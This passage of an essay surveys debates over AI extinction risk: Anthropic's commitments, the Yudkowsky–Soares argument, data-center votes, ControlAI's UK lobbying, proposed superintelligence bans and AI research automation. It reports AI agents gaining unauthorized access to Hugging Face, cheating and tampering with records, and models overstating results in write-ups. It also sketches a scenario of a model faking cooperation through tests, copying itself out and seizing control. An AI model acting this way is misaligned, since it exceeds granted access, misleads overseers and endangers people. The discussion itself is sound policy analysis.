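The public record on Anthropic is mixed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats accusations that the company opposed mandatory safety plans and whistleblower protections while presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight. It also says Anthropic quietly removed commitments from its Responsible Scaling Policy, including one to plan for pauses. These are a critic's accusations, but anyone can check the one about removed commitments by comparing the policy's published versions.

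Even when a company breaks a promise, it is hard to tell whether the company was sincere. Amodei argued for slower development in an essay published weeks before the filing, yet Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic won't slow down alone. A sincere company might reason that if it stopped alone, less careful rivals would take the lead, but a cynical company would say the same to justify building and selling more. One way to tell them apart would be to offer a binding agreement that covered every major developer and see who signed.

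In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complains that some of the people warning about AI in 2023 and 2024 used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He wants a sober, practical discussion instead. Someone who wanted as much alarm as possible wouldn't write this, although a calmer warning may also be easier to sell to governments and large companies.

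Researchers could more easily test whether a warning is useful. They could show potential customers and investors the same description of an AI model, add an extinction warning to half the copies, and compare how much people would pay with and without the warning. Neither Hanna and Bender nor O'Sullivan offers such a comparison. If the warning raised the price, the marketing argument would be much stronger, but if it lowered the price, critics would have to rely on the argument about political influence.

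Even a high price wouldn't prove that anyone was lying. Someone who sells smoke alarms profits from fear of fire and may also sincerely fear it. An AI company, unlike the alarm seller, builds the hazard it warns about, but it can also profit from a fear that its founders sincerely hold. Founders who believe that superintelligence is near and dangerous attract employees and donors who agree with them, and people more easily believe things when their salaries depend on them. Amodei was writing about AI accidents in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, so he didn't invent his concern to promote the company. There is more reason to be suspicious of the belief that the best response to the danger is for a careful company to build the technology first, because Anthropic's business depends on that belief.

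## What is lost when superintelligence is left out of the argument?

Campaigners who find that warnings of extinction persuade few people can talk about jobs, children or electricity bills instead. Some of the people most worried about superintelligence think this is a mistake. They expect the worst danger to come from systems unlike any that exist, so they doubt that today's tests will reveal it or that remedies for today's harms will prevent it. Since 2025, many of them have openly asked for a ban. Their critics reply that superintelligence is a confused idea that leads to bad policy. Two campaigns in 2026 give some evidence about whether to raise superintelligence or focus on nearer concerns. American towns voted on data centers for mostly local reasons, while a British group called ControlAI told lawmakers bluntly that AI might kill everyone.

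### The case for keeping it

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves out a condition. They expect everyone to die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*. Even a sympathetic *Book review* adds "probably" before "dies".

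They add an account of how companies make modern AI to Bostrom's older argument:

1. Developers don't write a model's goals into it. They adjust billions of numbers until the model does well in training, and they can't read its goals from the numbers.
2. A model can do well in training with a goal that differs from the one its developers wanted. Evolution similarly favored people who liked energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy.
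3. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would have reasons to take resources that people need, and would be able to take them.
4. People would not get a second attempt.

Because of the last step, Yudkowsky and Soares put limited trust in tests of present models. In a passage reproduced in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they divide time into Before and After AI becomes capable enough to kill everyone. Developers have to do all their safe testing Before, but the results have to hold After.

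A hypothetical example shows how good behavior now could reassure people too much. Imagine a person who thinks a safety method is as likely to fail in a superintelligence as to work. If it will work, today's model has a 95 percent chance of passing a safety test. If it will fail, today's model still has a 90 percent chance, because most of the problems appear later. A pass should then raise the person's confidence in the method only from 50 to 51 percent, while a failure should lower it to 33 percent. Someone with these beliefs can treat the break-ins of 2026 as bad news and take little comfort from clean results without being inconsistent.

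That conclusion depends on how often today's model would pass under a doomed method. If it would pass only half the time, a pass should raise your confidence to 66 percent. So the disagreement is largely about how closely the systems of Before will resemble those of After. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, expects a close resemblance. "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models," he says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that some system will still be the first that could kill everyone, however small the step to it. But the time before that step matters too. A commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of their institute's views, thought that three years of working with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about three times less likely.

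Lawfare's reviewer concluded that the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would manage to overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. I. J. Good and Bostrom left much the same questions open, and no test of a current model can answer the second question.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, most existing rules are far too weak. Under California's SB 53, for example, a large developer could publish an honest assessment that its next model is extremely dangerous and then release it. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, goes much further. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely, and strong public support. Its signatories ranged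 from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, which proposed no policy, this one proposes a drastic policy. It mentions extinction only as the last of several concerns, after the loss of livelihoods and freedom. Campaigners can therefore keep superintelligence in the argument without leading with extinction.

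### Forty votes against data centers

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centers, and the side that wanted limits won 40. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that favored them. The approved measures included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding.

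The reasons reporters gave were mostly local. Trapnell (2026) lists water, electricity, land and noise in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Betz (2026) adds local control in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, and Mahoney (2026) adds pollution in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

Such votes could slow the development of superintelligence a little if enough places refused data centers, because training the largest models takes enormous ones. But a company that one town turns away can try another town or country, and it can train a more dangerous model in the buildings it already has. The bans also treat a building that streams films the same as one that trains frontier AI. They don't require anyone to test a model, report an incident or be able to shut a system down. A quiet data center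 with its own clean power supply would satisfy many of the objections and be just as useful for building a superintelligence.

In March 2026, British MPs proposed a very different kind of data-center law. Their amendment to a cybersecurity bill would let a minister order data centers or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency that threatened many lives, national security or critical infrastructure. This power is meant for a loss of control over AI, and people worried about data-center noise have no reason to ask for it.

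The votes may still matter politically. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, Trapnell reports that Sherrod Brown made data centers central to his successful Senate campaign. Politicians who had thought voters didn't care about AI now have reason to reconsider. Trippenbach and colleagues had hoped that campaigns on nearer concerns would lead to measures that also reduce catastrophic risk. In this case, nearer concerns quickly led to binding rules, but the rules addressed those concerns rather than catastrophic risk.

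### ControlAI's blunt message

ControlAI took the opposite approach. In December 2024 its staff began writing to British lawmakers they didn't know to ask for meetings. The group's founder, Andrea Miotti, writes in *ControlAI's 2025 impact report* (2026) that the staff described the danger "without mincing words" and that about half of the lawmakers they briefed later supported the campaign.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* gives the most detailed account of the campaign's results. It was co-written by lgonza of the Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 supporters, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The often-repeated claim that it won over more than a hundred British parliamentarians is true only if those 32 are included. The Westminster supporters were almost evenly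 divided between the two houses, so roughly 46 of the 650 MPs had signed.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which they also signed, is milder than the briefings. It notes that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI executives have called extinction risk a global priority. The supporters themselves say that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. They neither predict extinction nor call for a ban. An MP from the governing party could sign mainly to remind ministers of that promise.

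Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter in September asking the prime minister to support a ban on building superintelligence. The letter was a harder test of support than the milder statement, which several of them had also signed. So a substantial number of lawmakers will publicly back ControlAI's real aim, which is impressive for a campaign with about three people working on Parliament.

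It is much less clear that the message deserves the credit. ControlAI's staff didn't also brief a separate group of lawmakers about jobs or deepfakes, so persistent personal meetings might have worked for any of these subjects. The half who agreed had also been willing to take a meeting. lgonza and a co-author call the campaign among the fastest they found in recent British politics, but that depends partly on whom they count. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, nearly twice as many MPs as ControlAI had after sixteen months, though the Pledge had well-known supporters and a sympathetic press, both of which ControlAI lacked when it started.

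The campaign has not yet changed the law. Ministers were already speaking cautiously about superintelligence, and one told Parliament in December 2025 that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). But the government declined to support the ban. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government was exploring narrower action on national security risks.

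ControlAI's supporters have also started to cite evidence from existing AI systems. Ben Lake, an MP who signed the statement, obtained a Commons debate on regulating advanced AI for 19 November, the first in the main chamber. In an interview beforehand, he warned about superintelligence and also mentioned AI systems that had hacked companies (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). Citing such evidence is probably easier now than in 2024, when there were no such break-ins to mention.

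### Is it honest to lead with something else?

Suppose a campaigner worries most about AI causing human extinction but talks to her neighbors about electricity bills. She isn't lying if what she says about the bills is true and she cares about them too, and she doesn't have to begin every conversation with her greatest fear. But if her neighbors later learn that she wants to stop AI research altogether, they may feel used, and AI companies would have an incentive to tell them.

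Leading with a lesser concern is most likely to fail when people can deal with it and leave the main one untouched. A doctor who worries about lung cancer might persuade a vain patient to stop smoking by talking about yellow teeth. This is fairly harmless if the patient stops smoking, but he could buy whitening toothpaste instead. Similarly, a town that negotiates cheaper electricity from a data center can settle its complaint about power bills without reducing the risk from superintelligence.

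Miotti gives a practical version of the objection. He thinks preventing superintelligence will require sanctions, inspections and years of attention, and that countries won't sustain that effort unless they really believe in the danger. That seems right for a global ban, but it applies much less to independent safety testing, which people can support for many reasons.

ControlAI has some of the same problem, since its statement leaves out the ban it wants. The bluntest campaigners can also mislead people by sounding too certain. "Everyone dies" is easier to remember than "everyone probably dies, under certain conditions", but people who hear only the short version don't learn how much of it is disputed.

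### Critics who would leave it out

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed the most thorough alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI will transform the world over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers before electric motors made much difference, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to need similar time to adapt to AI. They also question the comparison behind the word "superintelligence". People have always extended their abilities with tools, so they think AI should be compared with people who use it. Chance may also limit how well any intelligence can do at tasks such as forecasting political events.

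They doubt that a company would give an AI system great power before it had proved reliable in less important work. A machine that took orders as literally as the one in the paperclip story would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that we don't know whether the risk is above zero. They would prepare for many possible futures by making society more resilient, for example with better computer security. They oppose limiting advanced AI to a few approved developers, because this would concentrate power and make one company's failure more damaging.

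The events of July 2026 are a problem for part of this argument. OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to Hugging Face before OpenAI had released the main model. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories does not protect against something that happens inside a laboratory. Hugging Face did contain the attack, however, as a resilient organization should. Resilience may keep working if AI's abilities keep growing gradually, but it would be much less useful against a system that could defeat every defense at once.

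Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, makes a more sweeping attack in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in July 2026. He argues that intelligence isn't a single measurable quantity, that self-improvement always reaches a limit, and that computers have no goals except those people give them. The first point is a good reason to test abilities separately, but a machine could be dangerous even if no single score measured its intelligence. To support the second, he imagines a web browser that keeps getting faster but can never deliver a page before you ask for it. The example shows that limits exist, but AI's limits could still be far above human ability.

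Kaplan supports his third point with the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed the day before. He writes that the AI finished its assigned task and "dutifully reported its results". Investigators later found widespread cheating and some attempts to tamper with records. Kaplan is still right that nobody found a goal beyond the test. But he accepts that a model can have a "bug" and fail to do what people intended. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about that kind of failure in a much more capable machine, so the third point doesn't answer them.

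Cal Newport doesn't think anyone knows how to build a superintelligence, but he argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that companies run reckless experiments because they believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race to build one. His view gives even a skeptic a reason to keep superintelligence in the argument, because a regulator who never mentions it will find it hard to explain why these companies take the risks they do.

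### What exactly would a ban cover?

Britain banned human reproductive cloning in 2001, although nobody had cloned a person, so the subtitle of Kaplan's essay, "You can't ban something that doesn't exist," is wrong. But Parliament could describe the forbidden procedure precisely, and Kaplan's better objection is that no test separates a superintelligence from the systems people already use.

Two bills from September 2026 show the difficulty of legislating on superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced one that ControlAI had drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that it covers systems that can seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or otherwise defeat the authorities. This describes the feared outcome well, but an inspector would need to recognize the ability before anyone built or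 used it. The bill therefore also provides for monitoring and restricting earlier steps toward superintelligence, but it is hard to choose those steps without banning a great deal of ordinary research.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules, and imprison violators for up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the target partly as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is broader and includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

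That is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, and a prosecutor could argue that GPT-6 Astra already qualifies. Supporters may want a margin of safety, but a voter who agreed to ban a machine far beyond human control might not expect the ban to cover a product already on sale. Neither bill is likely to pass, because private members' bills like Sobel's rarely become law and Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar announced theirs.

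### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a form of existential risk that doesn't depend on superintelligence. Her *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes decisive risk, in which very advanced AI causes an abrupt catastrophe, from accumulative risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until it can't survive a shock.

In one possible decisive catastrophe, a company hands most of its research to AI agents, and each model helps build a better one. One model ends up with a goal its developers didn't intend, but it passes their tests because cooperation is useful to it. It copies itself to outside computers and acquires money. Once it can defeat any attempt to stop it, it disables power grids and releases an engineered virus, which is the first sign of trouble most people notice.

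An accumulative catastrophe might begin with fraud and fake videos so common that people stop believing official announcements. Automation puts many people out of work, tax revenue falls and governments weaken. Meanwhile, banks, hospitals and power companies hand routine control to similar AI agents, and the employees who could do the work by hand retire. Then a cyberattack cuts power in several countries. A healthier society would have recovered, but these countries can't coordinate repairs. They blame one another and go to war.

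A example with invented numbers shows how the second danger could build up unnoticed. Suppose a severe shock has a 5 percent chance of happening each year. If society has a 1 in 10,000 chance of never recovering from it, the annual risk of permanent ruin is 1 in 200,000. If accumulated damage raises the chance of never recovering to 1 in 100, the annual risk rises a hundredfold, to 1 in 2,000, even though shocks are no more frequent and each of the harms that caused the rise looked like an ordinary policy problem.

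Fortune (2026) compares the lawmakers' fear of superintelligence to a frog that doesn't know it is being boiled. Kasirzadeh uses the same image for accumulative risk, which it fits better because the water heats gradually, while the decisive path ends abruptly.

Her distinction helps people who campaign on present harms, because reducing fraud or keeping manual controls could also reduce existential risk. But the accumulative path is also open to doubt, because societies have recovered from terrible losses, including the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's population. Anyone who calls a collapse existential has to explain why people would never rebuild. The two paths can also combine, since a misaligned AI could more easily take over a society that had already handed it the controls. Measures against the accumulative path would make such a takeover harder, but they wouldn't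 determine when a company should stop building more capable models.

### How hypothetical is superintelligence now?

More information about present systems may not settle the argument. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. The guests disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about current facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of AI and both consider extinction unacceptable, but LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block attacks by other AI, while Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. One podcast's guests don't represent all experts, and the language models had to fill in unstated premises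 for about three-quarters of the conclusions in the whole collection. Still, the finding suggests the most useful evidence would test the forecasts.

The forecast that AI will speed up its own development is now partly testable. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

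This doesn't mean that AI does 46 percent of OpenAI's research, but a simple formula shows what even that would imply. If AI did a share *p* of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would speed up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.46, research would go about 1.9 times as fast, compared with ten times at 0.9 and a hundred times at 0.99. An intelligence explosion therefore depends heavily on the last and hardest parts of the work. In practice the gains would be smaller, because researchers would still have to check the agents' results and wait for experiments to run.

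Inventing new methods may be one of those hard parts. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

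These findings are compatible because OpenAI measured success on tasks that a researcher had already chosen, while Epoch AI left the models to find the idea. One invention is a small sample, and the same models might do better on another. Two newer models did better on this one without fully solving it, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it. To repeat the test fairly, Epoch AI will need a new method that isn't in the next model's training data.
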